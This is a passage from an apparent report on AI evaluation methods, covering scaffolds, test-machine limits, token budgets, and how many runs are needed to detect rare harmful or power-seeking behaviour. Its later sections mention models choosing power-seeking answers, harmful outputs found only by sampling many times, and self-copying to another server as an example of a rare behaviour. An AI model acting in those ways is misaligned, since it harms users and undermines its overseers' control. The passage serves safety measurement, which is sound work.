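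A more serious weakness of the study is that the scaffolds didn't all have the same tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. In Starace's regression, Opus gained about equally from both planning scaffolds, as one would expect if the search tool caused much of the gain. The planning scaffolds did share their tools, so comparing them with each other isolates the effect of their structure. The clearest effect was that planner-then-executor hurt Haiku, which got only 23% right on Level 1, some 16 to 23 points below its score in Planner-Actor-Rater.

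Starace also ran every model with reasoning switched off, contrary to the registered plan, because pilot runs showed costs were hard to predict. A scaffold that makes the model write out a plan may partly substitute for the missing reasoning, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use. The study completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs, leaving half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level incomplete. It shows that the scaffold can change a score by more than 10 points on this kind of task, but the figure of 28 is not a reliable estimate of how much scaffolds matter in general.

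### Why coding results disagree

The published effects on coding benchmark scores range from almost nothing to nearly 50 points. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up such a test.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one scaffold, has recorded larger gaps between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite its results on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the problems in SWE-agent, a scaffold designed for repairing code, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort dropped from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by nearly 48 points.

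Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed this leaderboard's results for 18 models across several benchmarks. After accounting for the benchmark and the cost of a run, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model. The effect of changing the scaffold also depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold in which the agent debugs its own code made every model more accurate. On GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to one built for research helped some models and hurt others. On most benchmarks, the ranking of models changed considerably between scaffolds.

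Most of these comparisons use the same baseline, the general-purpose scaffold, in which the model must take every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues point out that their results are relative to this baseline. If it suits many models badly, switching to almost any other scaffold will look like a large improvement.

METR compared working scaffolds and found a much smaller effect. It had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's own scaffold. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions and others rate them, and only the highest-rated action is carried out. METR then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the two performed about equally well. Codex beat Triframe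 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models.

This result is decent evidence against critics' suspicion that METR's simple scaffolds were holding models back, at least for these two models from 2025. But a time horizon is a coarse measure of such effects. On METR's curve, each doubling of h raises the success rate on tasks at the original horizon by about β/4, where β is the slope. If β is 0.6, a scaffold that raises success on those tasks from 50% to 60% multiplies the horizon by only about 1.6. That is within METR's usual error of about a factor of two, though running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of the error. So one of the scaffolds could still have a modest advantage.

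Vats and Golev also found small differences in success. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, in which an agent works through a computer's command line. For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between any two of the three scaffolds, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. Eight points is only four tasks out of 50, so the study was too small to rule out gaps like those at Epoch AI. The scaffolds differed far more in the number of tokens used per solved task, which varied by up to 40 times. That variation wouldn't affect success rates under a generous token limit, but would under a tight one.

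These findings may differ because of what each scaffold gave the model. The scaffolds that METR and the ICML study compared all had a working loop and adequate coding tools, and switching between them changed little. The gaps above 20 points mostly involve a scaffold that gave the model an awkward way to act or lacked a useful tool. This explanation is a conjecture, because no one has isolated these components across many models, and Gundlach and colleagues say their data are too coarse to do so. But it fits the results on ARC-AGI-3, where the difference between the scaffolds is well documented.

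### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, initially defended its standard scaffold by telling OpenAI that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize itself tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds when the model came out in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". The standard scaffold passes on only the visible notes the model keeps, while the adapter preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long games.

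Later models show the same effect. Most of the figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model, presumably the score with an adapter.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

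With the standard scaffold, Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon is far behind both. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first and the three are within 3 points of each other. Someone with only the standard scores would conclude that Gemini 4 Argon fails half of this benchmark, when it can do nearly all of it.

The scaffold also changed how much reasoning effort affected the score. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort. With the standard scaffold, it scored 62.7% at the highest effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. It may have scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the scaffold keeps. An evaluator who tested only the standard scaffold would have found a large effect of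 reasoning effort that almost disappears with the adapter.

ARC Prize says the two scaffolds measure different things, and now publishes both scores. This is sensible, although the standard scaffold is not entirely neutral. It gives every model the same interface, but a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when that reasoning disappears. In other tests, the interface to the developer's servers can have a similar effect. Epoch AI cites MiniMax's report that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that many evaluators use.

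Comparisons over time can also mix the effects of a better model and a better scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a better scaffold. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

### Memory, processors and broken test machines

The computer an agent works on can change its score even when the model and scaffold stay the same. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test machines. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traced the discrepancy to how strictly the system enforced each task's recommended memory and processor limits.

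An agent usually works in a container, an isolated workspace on a larger machine. Each container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's hosting company let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six settings, from a strictly enforced limit to no limit. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

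Fewer crashes explain only part of those 6 points. As resources rose to three times the recommended level, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that hadn't crashed before. With more memory, the agent could use approaches that were previously impossible, such as installing large software packages.

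One task required a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models began by installing the usual Python libraries for data analysis, and under tight memory limits the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and used very little memory. A strict limit therefore favours economical agents, while a loose one favours agents that make good use of plentiful resources. Either could be a fair test, but the scores aren't comparable unless the evaluator states the limit.

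The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it hasn't measured this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving machines for its tests, but this is harder for an outsider.

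Sometimes part of a test doesn't run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. Counting the other 23 as failures could have lowered the score by up to 4.6 points. Epoch AI still thinks the environment usually matters less than the scaffold, and the sizes of the measured effects support this.

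### A common scaffold or a tailored one

An evaluator can put every model in the same scaffold or adapt the scaffold to each model. A common scaffold suits a ranking, but the ranking holds only for that scaffold. Zhang and colleagues express this by splitting the variance of scores over a set of models and scaffolds into three parts:

total variance = model + scaffold + interaction

The interaction between model and scaffold arises because a given scaffold helps some models more than others. Suppose (with invented numbers) that model A scores 60% in a plain scaffold and 62% in an elaborate one, while model B scores 50% and 70%. Model A leads by 10 points in the plain scaffold and trails by 8 in the elaborate one, though on average it is ahead by one point. Which model is better therefore depends almost entirely on the scaffold, and testing in only one would hide this.

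Zhang and colleagues argue that among comparable frontier models, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common scaffold, while moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5 points. The models' scores were close partly because only leading models were compared. A wider selection would show larger differences, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much model choice matters in general. The 9.5-point gain is still a good reason to disclose the scaffold.

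A tailored scaffold is the better choice for estimating a model's maximum capability. Any success achieved without cheating shows that the model can do the task with that support, so Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several scaffolds and taking the best result. This takes skilled labour as well as computing time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon study and put less effort into the others. Such uneven effort can make the favoured models look more capable relative to the rest than they are.

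An engineer who keeps tailoring a scaffold until the score rises may be adding help that works only on the test tasks. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this happened with some of the specialist scaffolds in their data. Developing the scaffold on separate tasks guards against this, but only if the final test tasks differ enough from them. It can also be unclear what counts as the model's own ability. In one of ARC Prize's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could write and run code, and it built small software libraries for individual games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

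Developers may be able to tailor models and scaffolds to each other in ways outsiders can't. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust the two together, which would make other scaffolds increasingly ill-suited to the model. METR found no sign of this for Opus 4.5 in its comparison, but noted that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 it didn't test, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 does.

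The right scaffold for measuring propensity is the one people actually use, because *Safety Under Scaffolding* showed that measured behaviour can change when a scaffold drops the answer options. When nobody yet knows how people will use a model, the evaluator has to test it in several likely scaffolds and report each result separately.

Testing every model in every scaffold is expensive because the number of runs is the product of models, scaffolds, tasks and repetitions. Starace suggests a cheaper check: repeat the benchmark in just one alternative scaffold and see whether the score stays similar. The alternative has to differ in what it gives the model, such as its tools or its memory of earlier steps. Otherwise, two scaffolds that both discarded the model's reasoning could produce similar scores on ARC-AGI-3 that were both 30 points too low.

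## How the token budget changes the result

The tokens a model reads and writes while working on a task are its test-time compute, as distinct from the computing used to train it. Limiting them keeps a test affordable and gives every model the same allowance. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, older models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost without improving their results. Since about November 2025, larger budgets have improved the best models' results, at least on hacking tasks.

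UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each re-ran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to keep the transcript within the model's context window. The agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

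### Ability as a curve

If ability depends on the token budget, a single score is one point on a curve. Let s(B) be the share of attempts that succeed within B tokens. UK AISI calls this a capability curve. One set of long runs is enough to draw it, because a run that solves the task after 4 million tokens counts as a failure at 2.5 million and a success at 5 million.

On the institute's hacking tasks the curve was close to

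s(B) = a + b log₂ B

so each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of points, b. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) explains the straight line by looking at single tasks. The chance of solving a given task follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero until the agent has had enough tokens and then climbing over a fairly narrow range. When a test contains tasks with very different token requirements, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve a few more, and the average rises smoothly. The slope b therefore depends partly on which tasks the evaluator chose. A test whose tasks all needed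 about 3 million tokens would produce a step instead of a line.

If a model's score is still rising with the token budget when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks with 100 million tokens per run. AISI reported that performance was still improving at that limit and would probably improve beyond it. The model failed to complete one network, Cooling Tower. A newer checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts, so the earlier failure was a poor guide even to what the same model would do a few weeks later.

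A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because a limit on turns or time, or a scaffold that handles long records badly, can flatten it. Estimating the results of short runs from long ones may also mislead, because an agent that knows it has only 2 million tokens might work differently from one that has 50 million, for example by submitting earlier. METR (2026), in a July post on ways of measuring ability, recommends telling the agent its budget and says the size of this effect is unclear.

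### Larger budgets on public benchmarks

The widest test of this is in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI paper by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026). They ran six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five public benchmarks in one ReAct scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, half with feedback on whether its submission was correct and half without. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. The researchers also used earlier data from two sets of hacking tasks.

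Three of the benchmarks are new here. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many disciplines, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that a grading model scores against doctors' criteria. The table compares the largest token budget in common use with the study's budget. The last column divides the gain by log₁₀(tested budget / usual budget), which gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

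| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

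McFadyen and colleagues describe both programming benchmarks as having little room for improvement. This seems right for SWE-bench Pro. But on Terminal-Bench, the gain is small mainly because the budget grew by only 37%, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it is based on 12 problems, each worth 8 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

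UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of the institute's work on budgets, gives a much larger figure for programming. Raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two programming benchmarks by about 25%, though the summary doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The two results are compatible because some public tests already allow budgets that cover most of the range from 1 to 10 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens will badly underestimate current models on these tasks, but one who uses the largest published budget will lose little on SWE-bench Pro.

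HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens didn't help. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps when an agent can check its own work, such as by running a program or trying out an attack, and a model answering a medical question can't test its answer in this way. McFadyen and colleagues also say the marking model may not have recognised better answers, or the scaffold may have suited the task badly.

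In these curves, an attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model couldn't know which one. The curves can't fall as the token budget grows, so they don't show when a model finds the right answer and then abandons it for a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They cite other research in which longer runs made models perform worse.

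On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 points if it didn't. A programmer with software tests can give an agent that kind of feedback, but a user asking a question can't if nobody present knows the answer. The 9-point gain is more realistic for that use.

### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent can put 10 million tokens into one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 1 million. A long attempt leaves time to explore and repair mistakes. With several short ones, an early wrong turn spoils only one of them. If p(B) is the chance that an attempt with B tokens succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds on a shared budget is

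pass@k = 1 − (1 − p(B/k))ᵏ

Suppose a short attempt at a puzzle succeeds 20% of the time and a long one 30%. Ten short attempts then have an 89% chance of solving it. But if a task takes at least 4 million tokens of work, ten attempts of 1 million tokens will all fail, while a single long attempt might succeed.

McFadyen and colleagues found both patterns. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens across ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the success rate by 28 points on HealthBench (with its marks converted to pass or fail) and by 19 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 6 points on Terminal-Bench and just under 3 on SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath. On those three benchmarks, the short attempts did better only near the top of the budget range, which for SWE-bench Pro was 23 to 30 million tokens. The newest models gained least from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4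 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

These figures assume that someone can pick out the successful attempt. In many hacking tests the agent has to retrieve a secret string, so an attacker can easily tell when an attempt has worked and can realistically keep trying until one does. For medical advice, pass@10 mostly measures whether there was a good answer among the ten.

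### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

UK AISI compared the time a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The data covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of the institute's own hacking tasks. With h for the human time, the relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens = c × h^α

with α between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between 10^0.7 and 10^1.0 times the tokens, or about 5 to 10 times as many. Under a fixed limit, short tasks still get a full attempt while the agent runs out of tokens on the long ones. An example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

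UK AISI also gives rough token counts: thousands for a task of a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise much faster than the power law predicts. Even with α at 1.0, an hour-long task should need only 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, but the increase from thousands to millions is nearer 1,000 times. The counts also fit poorly with the institute's own results. Mythos Preview finished all six of its longest hacking tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, within 2.5 million tokens per attempt, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Perhaps the counts describe typical runs and the power law describes the runs that used the fewest tokens. In July the institute described the analysis behind the law as forthcoming, and until it is published the exponent and the counts shouldn't go into the same calculation.

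The estimate of the exponent α is probably too low, because the data include only solved tasks and so leave out long tasks that needed more tokens than any evaluator allowed. Individual tasks also scatter widely around the trend.

Even so, the law helps apply a distinction from Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. An agent's token use can grow because it takes on larger jobs, which would also cost more if a human did them, or because it uses more tokens for the same job. When α is at or below 1, tokens per hour of human work don't rise with task length, and at 0.7 they halve with each tenfold increase in length. Long tasks therefore seem to need large budgets because they involve more work, not because agents use tokens more wastefully on them.

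Part of the appetite for tokens comes from the scaffold, which at each step sends the model its record so far. If every step adds d tokens to the record and the budget counts the re-reading, n steps use about

d × n²/2

tokens. Doubling the budget then allows only about 41% more steps. Compaction interrupts this growth by shortening the record. *Beyond Task Success*, a November 2026 benchmark paper, found the same tendency in practice: for all 27 models in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), token use grew more than proportionally with the number of steps. Failed runs also took about twice as many steps as successful ones, so much of the money an evaluator spends on a higher limit goes to runs that fail anyway.

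### Time horizons under a larger budget

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so it directly lowers the measured time horizon. UK AISI's estimate of one recent model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. At the frontier, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

The budget grew 20-fold here, and the frontier horizon grew sevenfold. If tokens had been the only obstacle, the power law would imply at least a 20-fold increase in the horizon, so the models must also be failing long tasks for other reasons. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless the institute has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation beyond anything it tested. The evidence supports a severalfold increase in the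 horizon much better than it supports the exact figure.

The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released in the year to mid-2026, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper has a doubling time 1.6 times shorter, so a horizon that seemed to double every 4.7 months would double about every 3. (UK AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months covers a longer period, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

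UK AISI believes newer models gain more from extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, while savings in tokens were uneven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reported a slightly different result in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. The largest useful budget grows over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend, and performance eventually levels off in every release period. Both accounts imply that a limit that was generous for last year's models can be too tight for this year's. However, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

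UK AISI knew that 2.5 million tokens was too little when it used that limit for its published trend. It kept the limit so that results would stay comparable over time, and because without it the best models solved nearly everything, so no horizon could be calculated. This is defensible for a trend, provided nobody treats the resulting horizon as the most a model can do.

### Falling prices

The price of a given level of performance is falling very quickly, which weakens the case for ignoring a result because it costs thousands of dollars to produce and few people could afford to repeat it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*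 (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA-Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and far more than the 47-fold drop that the average rate would give.

None of those five benchmarks has an agent working for hours, so the rate may differ for the tasks that worry evaluators most. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released five months later, cost $0.28. The comparison excludes tasks that only one of them could solve reliably. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek's model got less far than a Claude model seven months older, so costs seem to fall first for abilities that are already well established.

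Long runs are expensive now, but not prohibitively so. In the same tests, a run of 100 million tokens with Opus cost about $85. Runs on Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which an agent rebuilds an existing program from scratch, have needed up to a billion tokens, which would cost about $850 at that rate. If the 13-fold yearly fall in cost applied, the same achievement would cost about $65 a year later and $5 the year after.

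Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that an expensive run today shows what many people will soon be able to do cheaply, so an evaluator who skips it loses that advance warning. Falling prices don't make evaluation correspondingly cheaper, because the newest models keep benefiting from larger budgets. Results from small budgets also matter, because they indicate what someone with little money can already do.

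### How large a budget is enough

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a very small token budget, almost no attempts succeed, so this cost is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. UK AISI suggests using the budget where the cost per success is lowest to get good estimates without overspending.

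Choosing the token limit with the lowest cost per success suits a question about economics better than one about danger. Suppose that 100 attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens cost $400 and 20 succeed, at $20 per success. With a limit of 50 million, they cost $1,500 and 28 succeed, at about $54 per success. The lower limit is cheaper per success, but a test that used it would miss eight successes, and an attacker with a valuable target would gladly pay $54 for one.

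For capability, UK AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", found by raising the budget until the hardest task a model can solve stops getting harder. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a related budget as the smallest at which a model reaches 95% of its accuracy without a limit and stays there at all larger budgets. On two sets of routine mathematics problems, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, no tested budget met the definition because accuracy never settled. The definition also requires a run without a limit, an expense evaluators hope to avoid.

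The reason a failed run ended also suggests whether a larger budget would have helped, and it is easier to check. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, the model had begun repeating itself in at least 92% of cases on four of the five benchmarks, so more tokens in the same set-up would probably have changed little. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs had used up their budget. An evaluator who finds runs ending this way should raise the limit before drawing conclusions about the model.

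Another way to save tokens is to run each task fewer times. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated success rate is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs. It doesn't shorten individual runs, though. A rare success late in a long run is easy to miss with few repetitions, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

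It would be even more useful to predict results at large token budgets from results at small ones. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation runs each of 107 tasks five times, with up to 50 million tokens per run, for a maximum of about 27 billion. But the tasks that a new model can solve for the first time were hard to predict from such short runs or from older models, so evaluators still need long runs for those tasks.

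## How many runs rare and collective behaviour requires, and what they cost

Longer runs leave less money for repeating them, and some behaviour appears only after a great many repetitions. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent the same kind of job n times and never sees it delete a file it should have left alone. If the agent really does this at a rate p, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

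(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n clean runs at a true rate of p, to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases in a million uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

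Even this bound assumes that the evaluator notices every case. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound rises to 6/n. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test, so 1,000 clean runs on tidy practice files reveal little about behaviour on a messy company server.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behaviour a single attempt per request can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

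A judge model marked these answers, and even a very accurate judge makes some mistakes over 10,000 attempts at each request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of the requests at least once by mistake. But the same judge flagged only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably explain only a small part of Llama's 74%.

### Forecasting what a small test didn't show

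Nobody runs a model three million times on every behaviour of concern, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that prompts differ enormously in risk. Each prompt has an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest ones. With enough users, someone will eventually send a riskier prompt than any in the test.

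Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows a power law,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−α)

They measure the elicitation probability of every prompt in a small test, fit the two constants to the ten highest values, and extend the line to larger n. As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the power law it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in n, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, even if no answer in the test had shown it.

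Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They had similar success forecasting how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking answer to multiple-choice questions under different instructions from a business customer.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error when deciding whether to release a model, and about a third of all the method's forecasts of the worst misuse prompt were too low. The forecast is also fragile because it uses only ten values. In the example above, measuring the second probability as 10^(−4.5) instead of 10⁻⁴ would cut the forecast from 1.7% to 0.3%. The test may also contain no prompts from the dangerous tail, which would give the line the wrong slope.

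The method assumes that future users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but attackers adapt, and people find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues didn't test such shifts. They also forecast across at most three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts, while a popular model receives billions of requests a day.

For most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating any answers. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues criticise the reliance on such hand-made proxies. Jones and colleagues also checked the method by sampling whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. It still worked fairly well, with an average error of 0.17 in the worst prompt's probability,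 but this check required at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts.

Angell and colleagues reduce the sampling with a standard technique, importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. With p(x) for the probability that the real model gives answer x, q(x) for the probability that the unsafe version does, and h(x) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

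rate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

A harmful answer that is 500 times more likely in the unsafe version of the model than in the original counts as 1/500 of a case. This weighting gave usable estimates of rates around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, when 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no cases. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on open models but not on most frontier ones. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change how often a request produced harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

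An outsider who can only send prompts and read replies can also reach rare events in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates prompts at random, keeps those with the most extreme responses, creates variations of these, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top tenth, three stages reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. About 200 evaluations can be enough.

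However, the method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, so that prompts can be ranked by how close they come to producing it. Eshra and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on excessively long answers, which suit the method well because length varies by degree. A yes-or-no behaviour, such as a model copying itself to another server, gives the search much less guidance. The prompts are also strings of tokens generated by a mathematical rule, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities aren't estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

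The best material for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release is a record of what users actually write. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the categories of misbehaviour that both covered. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for the difficult prompts.

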